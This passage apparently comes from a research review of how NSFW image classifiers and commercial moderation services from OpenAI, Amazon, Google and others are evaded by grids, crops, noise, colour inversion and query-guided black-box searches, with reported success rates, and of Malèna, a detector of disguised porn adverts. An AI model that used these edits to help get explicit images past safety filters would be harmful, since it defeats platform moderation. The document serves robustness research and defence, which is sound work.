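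In other tests, classifiers did little or no worse on generated or drawn images than on real ones. In *Rethinking Machine Unlearning in Image Generation Models* (2025), a detector found at least one nude body part in 74.7% to 78.3% of nudity images, whether the set was real or generated. *Advancing Content Moderation* (2024) tested seven models on 400 photographs of naked people, 400 pornographic cartoons and 500 pornographic sketches. All seven missed fewer cartoons than photographs. OpenAI's moderation model missed 33% of the photographs, 7% of the cartoons and 32.6% of the sketches.

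That comparison also mixes style with content, because the cartoons and sketches were pornographic while many of the photographs showed people standing or sitting naked in forests, shops and streets. OpenAI defines its sexual category as content meant to arouse, so some of the photographs counted as misses may fall outside it. The results do show that drawn nudity is not always harder to detect than photographed nudity.

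### How a grid loses detail

If a classifier with an input of 224 by 224 pixels receives a 4 by 4 grid, each picture in it gets

224 / 4 = 56 pixels per side, and 56 × 56 = 3,136 pixels in all

Each picture takes up a quarter of the image area in a 2 by 2 grid, a ninth in a 3 by 3 grid, and a sixteenth in a 4 by 4 grid. A body part that would span 40 pixels in a full-size picture spans 10 in the 4 by 4 grid. The version of CLIP behind LAION's detector divides its input into 256 squares of 14 by 14 pixels, and one picture in that grid covers 16 of them. A person looking at the upload loses much less detail, because the website can display the original file at full resolution.

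Besides losing detail, a grid has internal borders and a layout that may be rare in the training images, which could also cause errors. However, a grid of explicit pictures repeats the evidence, which should make it easier to flag. The UnsafeBench experiment cannot separate these effects. Classifying each cell separately would restore the full input size, but a 4 by 4 grid would then take 16 runs of the model instead of one.

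Grids also need a labelling rule, since most of the cells may be harmless. Hive labels a collage by its most explicit picture, but the model still has to recognise that picture at its reduced size.

### Crops, covers and overlays

If a crop cuts the explicit part out of an image, the remaining picture may be harmless, in which case a lower score is correct. A tight crop can instead keep the explicit part but remove the face, limbs and room around it, which may have helped the classifier recognise a naked body. It also enlarges the explicit part, which gives the classifier more detail, so the score could rise or fall.

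Covering a body part with a bar or sticker removes local evidence, so a body-part detector such as the current NudeNet may detect nothing. A whole-image classifier can still respond to bare skin, pose and setting. Researchers can see which areas it relies on by covering each in turn and recording how the score changes.

Whether covering the nipples and genitals counts as an attack depends on the policy. Hive labels partial nudity as suggestive if hands or objects cover these areas, but labels full nudity as NSFW even when they are covered. A platform that follows these definitions should expect a lower score for covered partial nudity, since the classifier has applied the rule correctly.

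Few controlled studies measure how cropping or covering affects NSFW classifiers. *Exploring the Vulnerability of the State-of-the-Art Content Moderation Image Classifiers*, a thesis, mentions earlier assessments of covering but studies other alterations. The 2019 study of pornography recognition offers only indirect evidence. Its body-part detector did very poorly on images of scantily clad people, and the study suggests that small coverings led the detector to falsely report nudity. On composition more broadly, *Red-Teaming NSFW Image Classifiers as Text-to-Image Safeguards* (Xie, Xie and colleagues, 2026) found that classifiers including GPT-4o and Gemini misjudged between 4.1% and 36% of synthetic nude and sexual images in varied contexts.

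The best data on overlays concern everyday objects. In *Benchmarking Robustness to Adversarial Image Obfuscations*, Stimberg, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2023), mostly from Google, built 22 visible alterations similar to ones people had used against Google's image policy classifiers. They include overlaid icons and patterns, colour changes, artistic styles and pictures placed inside other pictures. The team applied them to ImageNet photographs grouped into 16 broad classes, such as dogs and birds. For each alteration, they searched for settings that caused many errors, then looked at 50 examples and accepted the settings only if at most two had become unrecognisable.

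The main score counts a photograph as correct only if the model recognises it under all three alterations reserved for testing. This imitates an uploader who tries several edits and needs only one to work. Larger models, and models trained on more data, generally did better. Adversarial training against tiny pixel changes did not help. The failure rates do not apply to nudity, because a small detail can decide whether a photograph is explicit, while a dog can be recognised from many parts of its body.

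### Painted nudity and wrongly flagged art

Policies differ on whether a painted version of an explicit photograph breaks the rules. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026), a benchmark for classifiers that must follow changing rules, includes a policy describing a museum archive that allows nudity in classical art but blocks photographs of swimwear. Another policy in the benchmark blocks exposed genitals and nipples with no exception for art. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) uses a policy that prohibits sexually suggestive art and non-sexual artistic nudity as separate categories. Hive lets customers choose between a general NSFW category, which includes artwork, and a "realistic" category, which exempts classical paintings and sculptures but covers photorealistic art.

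Training labels also teach some classifiers to treat a painterly look as evidence that an image is safe. According to *LAION-5B* (2022), LAION put pictures from WikiArt, an online art collection, into a "drawing" class that its early classifier treated as safe, and put explicit anime-style images into a separate unsafe class. Such labels make a classifier less likely to flag paintings, but they could also lower the unsafe score of an explicit photograph edited to look like a painting.

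In *An Art-centric perspective on AI-based content moderation of nudity*, Riccio, Curto and colleagues (2024) measured how often three open classifiers flag art. The campaign group Don't Delete Art gave them 143 contemporary works showing nudity, all censored by social media and other online services between 2016 and 2023. The researchers added 3,173 nudes from WikiArt and 3,043 pornographic images from Reddit. The table gives the percentage of each set that the classifiers flagged.

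| Classifier | Censored artworks | WikiArt nudes | Pornography |
|---|---|---|---|
| NudeNet | 34.7 | 8.0 | 95.8 |
| Open-NSFW 2 | 47.9 | 35.8 | 94.7 |
| Private Detector (from the dating app Bumble) | 21.5 | 7.4 | 72.2 |

Private Detector flagged the least art but missed more than a quarter of the pornography. Riccio and colleagues conclude that it is more permissive about nudity rather than better at recognising art. NudeNet raised far fewer false alarms than Open-NSFW 2 on the WikiArt nudes and caught slightly more pornography, so a better model can reduce false alarms without missing more pornography.

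All three classifiers flagged the censored works more often than the WikiArt nudes. Style may be part of the reason, since 67% of the censored works were photographs or photorealistic drawings. Selection also affects the comparison, because every censored work had already been removed from some platform. NudeNet's 34.7% rate on these works therefore does not estimate how often it flags contemporary art in general. Riccio and colleagues also counted every artwork as safe, although they acknowledge that some artists deliberately blur the line with pornography and that scholars disagree about whether art and pornography can overlap.

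If a developer retrained NudeNet to ignore style, and it then flagged painted nudes as often as it flags the mostly photographic censored works, it would wrongly flag about 347 of every 1,000 WikiArt nudes instead of 80. The change might catch more repainted pornography, but artists and museums would have more of their work wrongly flagged, and a platform that allows art would need people to review the extra flags.

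More training examples did not solve the problem for contemporary art. Riccio and colleagues fine-tuned the three classifiers on WikiArt nudes and pornography, which raised accuracy on new images from both sources above 95%. Yet all three passed only about 60% of the censored artworks, whereas Private Detector had passed 78.5% before the training. The models had apparently learned to recognise the kind of art in WikiArt rather than artistic nudity in general.

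Models that connect images with language may be better at telling artistic nudity from pornography. *GuardPaint* (2026) reports that the vision-language model InternVL-3.5 correctly classified classical nude sculptures as safe, though it gives no separate error rate for them. Riccio and colleagues used CLIP to compare each image with phrases such as "fine art nudity" and "sexually explicit nudity". This method passed 84.7% of the censored artworks and 97.9% of the WikiArt nudes, but it caught only 82.8% of the pornography. None of the pornographic images it missed showed intercourse, and most showed women in refined poses and lighting, so CLIP may have misclassified careful studio photography as art.

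## The first tests of commercial services

Vendors of moderation APIs keep their models private, so outside researchers can't compute gradients and can only send altered pictures and compare the results. In *Google's Cloud Vision API Is Not Robust To Noise*, Hosseini, Xiao and Poovendran (2017) tested Cloud Vision, the Google product that includes SafeSearch, through its demonstration page on 7 April 2017. They took 100 ImageNet photographs and added salt-and-pepper noise, which sets randomly chosen pixel values to their minimum or maximum. If the service still recognised a picture, they added more noise and tried again. Every photograph eventually received completely different labels. The service labelled a noisy teapot "Biology" and a noisy airplane "Bird", although a person could easily recognise both objects.

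Gaussian noise, which shifts every pixel value by a random amount, had similar effects. It also stopped the service from detecting faces in portraits and from reading text, though the portraits needed more noise on average than the ImageNet photographs.

Hosseini and colleagues suggested that noise could get inappropriate images past a filter, but they tested no such images. General labels are probably easier to change than a nudity classification. Cloud Vision chose among thousands of labels, so a modest shift in the model's output could change the top ones, whereas an explicit picture passes a filter only if its score falls below the threshold. Goodman and Wei later tested noise, rotation and removal of colour on four vendors' general image classifiers in *Cloud-based Image Classification Service Is Not Robust To Simple Transformations* (2019). These edits succeeded almost every time on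 Google's, Microsoft's and Clarifai's services, and about half the time on Amazon's.

### Searches guided by the service's answers

Unlike adding random noise, a query-guided search uses each answer from the service to choose the next change to the picture. This lets a black-box attacker approximate a gradient attack. An attacker who can see scores can estimate the gradient by submitting slightly different copies of a picture and comparing their scores.

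Estimating a single gradient by comparing two copies of a 224 by 224 picture for each of its 150,528 pixel values would take 301,056 queries. In *Exploring the Space of Black-box Attacks on Deep Neural Networks*, Bhagoji, He and colleagues (2017) changed many pixels together, which gives a coarser estimate but takes far fewer queries. They tried this on Clarifai's NSFW classifier and its broader content moderation model. Clarifai was a company that sold image recognition over the internet.

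The first version of their work, dated 27 December 2017, gives no success rate for Clarifai. The 2018 conference version, *Practical Black-box Attacks on Deep Neural Networks using Efficient Query Mechanisms*, reports 95.2% on the NSFW classifier. That figure comes from only 21 images, which were the ones Clarifai's model flagged out of 30 that the team considered clearly NSFW. The search got 16 of the 21 past the model, a success rate of 76.2%. Bhagoji and colleagues then adjusted the search and tried again on the five failures, which raised the total to 20. Successful searches took an average of 228 queries, and the team reported a time of roughly a minute per image.

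The 76.2% rate is the better estimate of how often the original search would work on new images, but with only 21 images, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 55% to 89%. The 95.2% rate applies when an attacker keeps adjusting the attack after each failure, as a determined uploader with access to the scores could. Both rates exclude the nine images that the model missed before any alteration.

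The content moderation model also failed on pictures of drugs and gore. In one example, it classified a photograph of a white drug and a syringe as "drug" with a confidence of 1.0. It classified the altered copy, in which both were still plainly visible, as "safe" with a confidence of 0.67.

Some services return only a decision, which gives an attacker less information. Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, showed that an attack can still succeed. It starts with a heavily altered picture that the model already misclassifies and moves it back towards the original, keeping only changes that preserve the mistake. They tried this on Clarifai's models for recognising brands and celebrities, and generally found them harder to fool than standard research models. The method needed about 1.2 million queries to produce a good result on one laboratory network. At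 the $1.50 per 1,000 queries that Google charged around 2019, one picture would have cost $1,800.

### Five services and 100 explicit pictures

In *Adversarial Examples Versus Cloud-based Detectors* (2019), Li, Ji and colleagues ran the first broad comparison of commercial services for detecting pornography. They tested AWS, Microsoft's Azure, Google, and the Chinese companies Baidu and Alibaba. They chose 100 pornographic pictures, 100 violent ones and 100 of politicians from Google Images and Baidu Images, labelled them by hand and shrank them to 224 by 224 pixels.

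The team first submitted the unaltered pictures and kept only those that a service flagged. For Google, that meant a rating of LIKELY or VERY_LIKELY. An attack succeeded only if it completely changed the verdict, so a drop from VERY_LIKELY to LIKELY did not count. Most of the remaining pictures had high scores, which made them harder to attack than borderline cases.

Li and colleagues used two families of attack. The first doesn't need scores from the service. It includes five simple edits: Gaussian noise, salt-and-pepper noise, conversion to greyscale, conversion to pure black and white, and a change of brightness. It also includes overwriting a limited number of scattered pixels.

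The second family uses the service's answers to guide a search. A local search tries small pixel changes and keeps those that reduce the score most. It builds on the method in *Simple Black-Box Adversarial Perturbations for Deep Networks* (Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan, 2016). A boundary search, adapted from a method by Brendel and colleagues, starts from a copy of the picture with the person painted over and restores as much of the original as it can while the service still passes it.

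To make the searches more efficient, the team used a separate segmentation model, which assigns every pixel to a class such as "person" or "horse", and changed only the person. Scattered pixel changes worked much better on the person than at random positions, which suggests that the services relied heavily on that part of the picture. The surroundings also mattered, at least for other subjects. In a preliminary test, Baidu's animal classifier got 40% of 100 animal photographs wrong when the team made everything except the animal white.

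The table gives the results for pornography. The last four columns are attack success rates in per cent.

| Service | Flagged before alteration, of 100 | Best simple edit | Scattered pixel changes | Local search | Boundary search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu | 95 | 100 | 13 | 34 | 46 |
| Google | 90 | 100 | 59 | not run | 78 |
| AWS | 84 | 100 | 50 | not run | not run |
| Alibaba | 67 | 100 | 12 | 19 | 36 |
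| Azure | 54 | 100 | 91 | 54 | 80 |

The table has gaps for practical reasons. The local search needs a numerical score, but Google returned only verbal likelihood ratings. AWS allowed 5,000 free queries a month, which was too few to run searches on hundreds of pictures.

The first column does not fully rank the services, because the test included no harmless pictures and a service could have scored well by flagging almost everything. Li and colleagues also excluded pictures that Alibaba's service marked for manual review, so human reviewers might have caught some of the 33 that it appears to have missed.

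Azure's service missed the most unaltered pictures and was also the easiest to fool with every method for which the services' results differed. Alibaba's missed a third of the unaltered pictures, but altering the rest rarely changed its classifications.

The guided searches succeeded less often than the best simple edit because they had to preserve more of the picture. The team accepted a boundary search result only if the search had restored more than 80% of the pixels it had painted over. Successful local searches changed very few pixels, an average of 142 out of 50,176 (about 0.3%) on Alibaba's service.

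These searches also took far fewer queries than the earlier decision-based method. For pornography, the median successful local search took 50 queries on Azure, 350 on Baidu and 618 on Alibaba. The median successful boundary search ranged from 240 queries on Alibaba to 1,710 on Baidu. On Google it took 660, which would have cost about $1 if the team had not stayed within the free allowances. These medians leave out failed searches, so the average number of queries made for each picture that got through was higher.

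Searching for an adversarial image through a vendor's API carries less risk than searching through a social network, where flagged queries could get the attacker's account suspended. *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* (Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr, 2023) found that at least half of the queries were flagged in the existing decision-based searches it measured.

### What the 100% figure measures

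The paper's 100% success rate on every service combines results from very different kinds of edits. This table shows them separately, again giving the success rate for pornography in per cent.

| Edit | AWS | Azure | Google | Baidu | Alibaba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greyscale | 11 | 22 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Gaussian noise | 46 | 56 | 54 | 2 | 3 |
| Pure black and white | 98 | 88 | 100 | 100 | 88 |
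| Brightness, increased until it worked | 100 | 100 | 99 | 55 | 96 |
| Salt-and-pepper noise, increased until it worked | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Only salt-and-pepper noise reached a 100% success rate on all five services, and Li and colleagues kept adding it until each attack succeeded. Any classifier will eventually fail if there is no limit on the strength of an edit, which is why Alecci and colleagues required a minimum similarity to the original. Li and colleagues chose a range of strengths that they thought kept pictures visible, but they set no minimum quality for a simple edit to count as a success.

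The amount of noise needed is more informative than the final success rate, which hides differences between the services. Every picture got past AWS, Azure and Google at a noise level where Baidu and Alibaba still detected many. The final rate also depends on feedback, since an attacker has to see the service's answer to know when to stop adding noise. Without that feedback, an attacker would have to guess the noise level, and would either fail more often or damage the picture more than necessary.

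The team measured damage with the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which depends on the average squared difference between two pictures:

PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(255² / mean squared difference)

A higher value means less damage, and Li and colleagues treated 20 to 40 decibels as the usual range for acceptable pictures. At 20 decibels, the typical difference is 25.5 brightness steps, a tenth of the full range. Pictures converted to pure black and white scored very low, and the team acknowledged that the conversion made the pornographic content much less visible. They also found that brightness changes large enough to succeed often seriously damaged image quality.

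PSNR and MS-SSIM are both imperfect guides because a picture made of black and white dots can differ from the original at nearly every pixel and still be recognisable. Li and colleagues reported that people could easily identify politicians in such pictures. A viewer of pornography probably cares more about the lost detail, so an edit that defeats a filter for political images may be of little use for explicit ones.

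Greyscale and Gaussian noise both scored well on PSNR, so their results better show how the services handled recognisable pictures. Greyscale succeeded at most 22% of the time. Gaussian noise worked on about half of the flagged pictures at AWS, Azure and Google, but on almost none at Baidu and Alibaba. Such noise had barely affected open classifiers in the UnsafeBench tests, but those tests limited its strength to a tiny perturbation budget.

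Even these lower rates leave out the pictures that each service had missed in their original form. Gaussian noise had nearly the same success rate on Baidu's and Alibaba's services, but with the original misses included, up to 7 of the 100 noisy pictures would pass Baidu's filter, up to 35 would pass Alibaba's, and up to 76 would pass Azure's.

Li and colleagues suggested that the Chinese services were more robust because Chinese companies face stricter censorship of pornography. Their results on violence fit that explanation to some extent. The local search fooled Baidu's violence detector on every flagged picture, but its pornography detector on only 34%. Scattered pixel changes showed the opposite pattern against Google, succeeding on 59% of pornographic pictures but only 8% of violent ones. However, Google had originally flagged only 30 of the 100 violent pictures, and those 30 may have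 been the most obvious and so the hardest to disguise.

### Why the old rates no longer apply

Li and colleagues tested the models as they existed in or before 2019. They reported the weaknesses to the vendors, who have since had years to retrain or replace those models. AWS extended its moderation labels in 2024, and OpenAI's current moderation service did not exist at the time of the test.

Outsiders can't easily tell when a result goes out of date. *Requirements of API Documentation* (2020) cites earlier research by the same team showing that vendors of cloud vision services did not adequately tell developers how those services changed over time. *Countering Inconsistent Labelling by Google's Vision API for Rotated Images* (2019) describes Google's service in passing as having become more robust over the previous few years, though still possible to fool. This is weak evidence, but it suggests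 that even the 2017 noise results were going out of date by the time Li and colleagues published theirs.

The test pictures also differed from ordinary uploads because Li and colleagues edited small pictures and sent them directly to the APIs in a format that preserves every pixel. Isolated dots fade when a service shrinks a larger photograph, and the team found that JPEG compression interfered with some of their attacks. Such processing would probably weaken scattered pixel changes and local searches the most and hardly affect greyscale.

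The samples were also small. Azure's rates come from 54 pictures, so each picture accounts for nearly two percentage points, and the team chose all the pictures by hand. A difference of a few points between two services therefore means little, but the gap between 2% and 56% for Gaussian noise is far too large to be chance.

Fixed edits have generally succeeded less often in more recent tests. Converting flagged pictures to greyscale got 11% of them past AWS in the test by Li and colleagues, but under 2% in a 2026 test by Alecci and colleagues on a different and much larger set.

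## The 2026 test of OpenAI, Amazon and Google

In July 2026, Alecci and colleagues published a far larger test, with about 600,000 queries to OpenAI's omni-moderation, Amazon Rekognition and Google's SafeSearch. They measured how often a simple edit changes a service's decision from unsafe to safe. In their main comparison, they limited how much an adjustable edit could degrade a picture. Li and colleagues had set no such limit for simple edits in 2019.

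### The edits, the pictures and the baseline

Four of the seven edits have adjustable strength: box blur, Gaussian blur, Gaussian noise and salt-and-pepper noise. Box blur replaces each pixel with the average of the square around it, and Gaussian blur does the same but gives the nearest pixels more weight. The three fixed edits change colour. Greyscale removes it, channel swapping reorders the red, green and blue values, and colour inversion replaces each value v with 255 − v. Inversion loses no information, since inverting the picture again restores the original.

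Five of these edits also appear in *Your Attack Is Too DUMB* (2023), which Alecci and Marchiori wrote with other colleagues. That study compared simple edits with computed attacks, mostly gradient attacks, on 72 image classifiers for tasks such as telling cats from dogs. Simple edits beat the computed attacks in only 24% to 30% of comparisons, mostly when the attacker's substitute model had a different architecture from the target. Someone attacking a commercial service usually faces that mismatch, so simple edits are worth testing there. The 2026 test omits the most effective edit from the 2023 study, a black square over part of the picture, which also altered the pictures most.

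Alecci and colleagues compared the three services on pictures from LSPD, a research collection of more than 500,000 pornographic and harmless images. They calculated that about 665 pictures would give a margin of error of five percentage points at 99% confidence, and rounded up to a random sample of 1,000 pornographic ones. The sample contains no harmless pictures, so the comparison does not measure false alarms.

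Before any editing, Google's service flagged 985 of the 1,000 pictures, Amazon's 962 and OpenAI's 912. The researchers used these decisions as the baseline and edited only the pictures that each service had flagged, so disagreements over policy did not count as successful attacks. They also cited earlier work suggesting that UnsafeBench contains mislabelled images, which was a reason not to rely on the dataset's labels.

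This baseline means that each service was tested on a slightly different set of pictures. The sets overlap heavily, because the services missed only 15, 38 and 88 pictures, so all three must have flagged at least 859 of the same ones. But OpenAI's set left out the 88 pictures that its service missed even without an edit, and many of those remained in the sets for Amazon and Google. This probably makes OpenAI's attack success rates slightly lower than they would be on a common set.

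### How the three services compared

The table gives attack success rates and, in brackets, the number of pictures that got through. For salt-and-pepper noise, the edited picture had to have an MS-SSIM of at least 0.6.

| Edit | Amazon | Google | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greyscale | 1.8% (17) | 1.1% (11) | 4.2% (38) |
| Channel swapping | 3.1% (30) | 0.8% (8) | 1.3% (12) |
| Colour inversion | 44.0% (423) | 6.3% (62) | 8.1% (74) |
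| Salt-and-pepper noise | 45.5% (438) | 31.7% (312) | 30.4% (277) |

The services differed most clearly on inverted pictures, where Amazon's missed 423 of the 962 it had originally flagged. Differences between the sets of pictures each service had flagged cannot explain this. At most 103 of Amazon's flagged pictures were outside the 859 that all three services shared. Even if all 103 had passed after inversion, 320 of the shared pictures, or 37%, would also have passed. Dependence on normal colours does not fully explain the result either, because Amazon's service handled greyscale and channel swapping well.

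Google's and OpenAI's services did about equally well on inversion and salt-and-pepper noise, and the small differences between them could be due to chance. On greyscale, OpenAI's service failed on 38 pictures, compared with 11 for Google's and 17 for Amazon's, and its higher failure rate is probably not due to chance.

The ranking changes when the pictures that each service missed before any alteration are included. Up to 476 of the 1,000 noisy pictures would get past Amazon's service, up to 365 past OpenAI's and up to 327 past Google's. After greyscale conversion, the figures are up to 55 for Amazon, 126 for OpenAI and 26 for Google. Most of OpenAI's 126 are the 88 pictures it had already missed, so a platform using that service would gain more from better detection of unaltered pornography than from protection against greyscale.

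The rates also depend on how the team converted each service's output into a yes or no. For Amazon, the team counted any moderation label as unsafe. In 2019, Li and colleagues recorded labels from Amazon's service for swimwear and revealing clothes as well as explicit nudity. If an edit removes the nudity label but leaves a milder one, the picture still counts as flagged. A platform that blocks only pictures with explicit labels would let more edited pictures through than the table suggests.

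A stricter platform, such as one that acts on a POSSIBLE rating from Google Cloud, would catch some of the edited pictures. The test did not measure how many harmless pictures such a platform would block, because the sample had none.

An uploader who can keep trying would succeed more often than the noise figures show, because Alecci and colleagues scored each picture only with the strongest noise that stayed within the similarity limit. Weaker noise sometimes succeeds where stronger noise fails, and an uploader could also switch to another edit. The paper does not report how many pictures passed under at least one of the seven edits. For Amazon, that share is at least 45.5%, the rate for salt-and-pepper noise alone.

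### OpenAI's results on other content

The team ran its wider tests only on OpenAI's service because it is free. The tests used 3,010 UnsafeBench pictures from the sexual, violence and self-harm categories, and all 11,605 pictures in Hateful Memes, a Meta dataset of memes whose meaning can depend on the image and its caption together. The service flagged 704 of the UnsafeBench pictures and 1,337 of the memes. The table gives the attack success rates for the fixed edits against this service.

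| Edit | LSPD (pornography) | UnsafeBench | Hateful Memes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greyscale | 4.2% | 16.3% | 13.6% |
| Channel swapping | 1.3% | 16.9% | 14.1% |
| Colour inversion | 8.1% | 34.7% | 21.5% |

Channel swapping hardly affected the pornography, but it got 119 of the 704 flagged UnsafeBench pictures through, probably because more of those pictures were borderline. LSPD's pornography is fairly uniform, and OpenAI's service flagged 91% of it, compared with only 23% of the UnsafeBench pictures. If many of the flagged ones scored just above the service's threshold, a small change would be enough to get them through. The paper gives no scores, so this is a guess, but *Your Attack Is Too DUMB* found a similar pattern. Computed attacks carried over between models most easily on the task that the models found hardest, telling men from women.

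The AI-generated pictures in UnsafeBench may also contribute. Qu and colleagues found that dedicated classifiers tended to be less confident about those. Nobody has checked whether OpenAI's service has the same weakness.

Not all of the 2,306 UnsafeBench pictures that the service passed should have been flagged. UnsafeBench as a whole contains more safe pictures than unsafe ones, and the paper does not report how many of the 3,010 tested pictures the original labellers had marked as unsafe.

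Within UnsafeBench, self-harm pictures were the easiest to get past the service at every similarity limit. Sexual pictures came next, and violent ones were the hardest at most of the limits. These rankings are based on averages across the edits, and the paper does not give the number of flagged pictures in each category, so the size of the gaps is uncertain.

Moderation tools also miss much harmful content that nobody has edited to evade them. *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models* (Giakoumoglou, Schinas and Papadopoulos, 2026) compared the output of automated moderation tools with human labels for 1,500 pictures made by five open image generators. Most of the pictures the tools flagged were harmful, but the tools missed many other harmful ones.

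The Hateful Memes result doesn't measure how well OpenAI's service moderates hate, although Alecci and colleagues present it as evidence about hateful content whose meaning comes from text and image together. They submitted each meme as a picture with no separate text, and OpenAI tells developers that its hate and harassment categories work only on text. The service returns a score of 0 in those categories for a picture alone, so it must have flagged the 1,337 memes for sexual content, violence or self-harm. The team had dropped the unsupported categories from UnsafeBench to keep this gap in coverage from distorting the results. The meme figures do show that edits change the service's decisions on captioned pictures.

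### Recognisable pictures and unlimited noise

The paper describes the edited content as still recognisable to people, but it relies on MS-SSIM and reports no human ratings. Each picture had to meet a minimum MS-SSIM, which is stricter than in the 2023 study, where the minimum applied only to the average similarity across a set. Even so, a blurred picture and a noisy one can have the same MS-SSIM while one shows far more explicit detail. Readers cannot judge this because the team censored the printed examples. Stimberg and colleagues inspected 50 examples of each alteration in their own test, and a check of that size would have been practical here.

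The team set no similarity limit for the fixed edits, but this matters little because those edits leave a picture's outlines intact. The lack of a limit matters much more in the team's third experiment, which looked for the weakest version of each adjustable edit that changed OpenAI's decision.

In that experiment, all 912 flagged pictures passed at some level of Gaussian noise, and 908 passed at some level of salt-and-pepper noise. Blurring was less reliable, with box blur failing on 128 pictures at every strength tested and Gaussian blur failing on 99. The 100% figure for Gaussian noise has the same weakness as the 100% that Li and colleagues reported in 2019, since enough noise will hide the content of any picture.

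The team also reports that for both kinds of noise, the median picture first passed at about 40% of the maximum strength tested, and describes many of the successful strengths as low or moderate. But the percentage depends on the maximum the team chose, so it does not show how damaged the pictures looked. The results under the 0.6 limit, 30% to 46%, are better evidence of a practical weakness, although the limit is only a rough guide to what a viewer can see.

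### Missing controls

Alecci and colleagues do not report sending any unaltered picture twice. If a service sometimes gives different answers for the same file, some of the apparent successes would have happened without an edit. The design makes this problem worse because it follows only pictures flagged the first time. A borderline picture that passes on the second attempt counts as a successful attack, while one that moves from safe to unsafe is never counted.

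Channel swapping changed Google's decision on only 8 of 985 pictures. A service that reversed itself on 1% of flagged pictures would produce about 10 such changes without any edit, so inconsistent decisions could matter for the lowest rates. They cannot plausibly explain the 423 inverted pictures that passed Amazon's service. The paper also describes no test in which the team opened and resaved pictures without editing them, which would have separated the effect of the edit from that of saving a new file.

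The paper also does not mention telling OpenAI, Amazon or Google about the results, whereas Li and colleagues had reported theirs to the vendors. The team released its experimental materials, so other researchers can repeat the test and add the missing controls.

### Does a foundation model make moderation more robust?

OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024) presented omni-moderation as a way for developers to build "more robust moderation systems". Omni-moderation is based on GPT-4o, a foundation model (a large general-purpose model that developers adapt to particular tasks). The announcement reported improvements in accuracy on 40 languages but gave no figures for altered pictures.

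Alecci and colleagues conclude that replacing a conventional classifier with a service built on a foundation model does not by itself provide reliable security. OpenAI's results are enough to support this, since its service runs on a foundation model and salt-and-pepper noise got 277 of 912 flagged pictures past it while keeping them fairly similar to the originals. The team therefore recommends using such services as one layer among several.

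The results do not show whether foundation models are more or less robust than conventional classifiers. Amazon and Google have not disclosed enough to establish whether their services already run on foundation models. Even if both use conventional classifiers, the three services would still differ in training data, thresholds and policies. OpenAI's service also had no consistent advantage. It did much better than Amazon's on inversion, about as well as Google's on noise, and worse than both on greyscale.

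Researchers could get closer to an answer by running the same edits on open models whose designs are known. They could compare conventional classifiers, such as NudeNet and Yahoo's, with newer ones, such as LLaVA-Guard and ShieldGemma 2. Alecci and colleagues leave the newer models to future work because those models need suitable hardware. Vision-language models did withstand the gradient attacks in UnsafeBench better, but those attacks changed each pixel very little, so the results are not direct evidence of how the models would handle heavy noise or inverted colours.

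The model behind omni-moderation was also probably almost two years old when the team tested it, since OpenAI was still documenting the version dated 26 September 2024 in June 2026. OpenAI's current developer guide pairs omni-moderation with GPT-6.2 Astra, a far more capable model, but only to score that model's conversations. According to the guide, OpenAI plans to keep upgrading the model behind omni-moderation, which could change the success rates in either direction without changing the service's name.

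Newer foundation models can be more accurate than a deployed moderation system. In September 2026, *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* compared several of them with the system used by the social network Bluesky, which relies on Hive for automatic labels. In a random sample of 1,000 posts, people judged 2.7% to be unsafe. Bluesky's system caught 12% of those and flagged no safe posts. Google's Gemini 3.5 caught 67%, but only 55% of the posts it flagged were unsafe. These percentages are rough because the sample had only about 27 unsafe posts, and they cover text and every kind of harm, not just nudity in images.

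That study did not alter any of the pictures in the posts it tested. A model that catches more ordinary violations could still classify a picture differently when somebody adds noise to it. Fine-tuning a model for safety did not guarantee accuracy. On the same posts, a specialised Llama Guard model had an F1 score of 0.14, while the general model it was built on reached 0.44.

### Comparison with 2019

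The 2019 and 2026 tests both included Amazon and Google, and both services did better in 2026. Amazon's service flagged 84 of 100 unaltered pornographic pictures in 2019 and 96.2% in 2026, while Google's went from 90 of 100 to 98.5%. Converting flagged pictures to greyscale got 11% of them past Amazon's service in 2019 and 1.8% in 2026. For Google, the rate fell from 4% to 1.1%.

The drop for Amazon is too large to be due to chance, even though the 2019 rate represents only about nine pictures and has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 6% to 19%. Google's earlier rate represents about four pictures, too few to establish much of a change.

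Amazon's improvement may be due to better models, but the two studies also used different pictures. Li and colleagues used small, hand-picked ones, whereas Alecci and colleagues drew a random sample from LSPD, a research dataset. LSPD has been public since 2022, so a vendor could have trained on it. Neither Amazon nor Google has said whether it did. If either did, its service would recognise these pictures more easily than new uploads.

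Salt-and-pepper noise succeeded every time in 2019 and on 46% and 32% of flagged pictures in 2026, but the tests differed, so the drop is not evidence of progress. Li and colleagues kept adding noise until each picture passed, while the 2026 test used a single noise strength per picture and a similarity limit. When Alecci and colleagues removed that limit for OpenAI's service, almost every picture passed. They did not test Amazon's or Google's service without the limit.

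The 2019 study did not test colour inversion, so Amazon's 44% could reflect an old weakness that nobody had measured or one introduced by a later model.

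## Altered images found on social platforms

In the tests on commercial services, researchers altered the images themselves. To find out what real uploaders do, Yuan, Tang and colleagues (2019), in *Stealthy Porn*, searched two Chinese platforms for pornographic adverts that existing classifiers had missed. The platforms were Tieba, the search company Baidu's discussion forums, and Sina Weibo, a microblogging site, and both banned explicit images. Between March and August 2018, the team collected 4,042,698 images and found 4,353 such adverts, about one in 930. Most promoted pornographic videos, websites or sex apps, and a few promoted gambling sites or drugs.

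### How Malèna works

An advert has to tell customers how to reach the seller and leave enough of the explicit picture visible to interest them. The team built a detection program called Malèna around these two requirements.

Before building Malèna, the team collected 250 of these adverts by hand, and all of them carried contact details. Malèna therefore checks each image for text or a QR code first and discards it if it has neither. Standard software could not read many of the QR codes because advertisers had distorted them so that only the scanner in the chat app WeChat could read them. The team wrote its own routine, which looks for the square markers in a QR code's corners at several brightness levels.

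Next, a network called Mask R-CNN draws a box around each person in the image. It also produces a mask, which marks the pixels in the box that belong to the person.

Malèna then crops each box and passes it to a second network, which classifies it as explicit or not. Along with the usual red, green and blue values, this network receives a mask value for each pixel, which helps it discount noise, lettering and stickers in the background. Malèna flags the whole image if any region is explicit, so an advertiser has to disguise every naked person in it.

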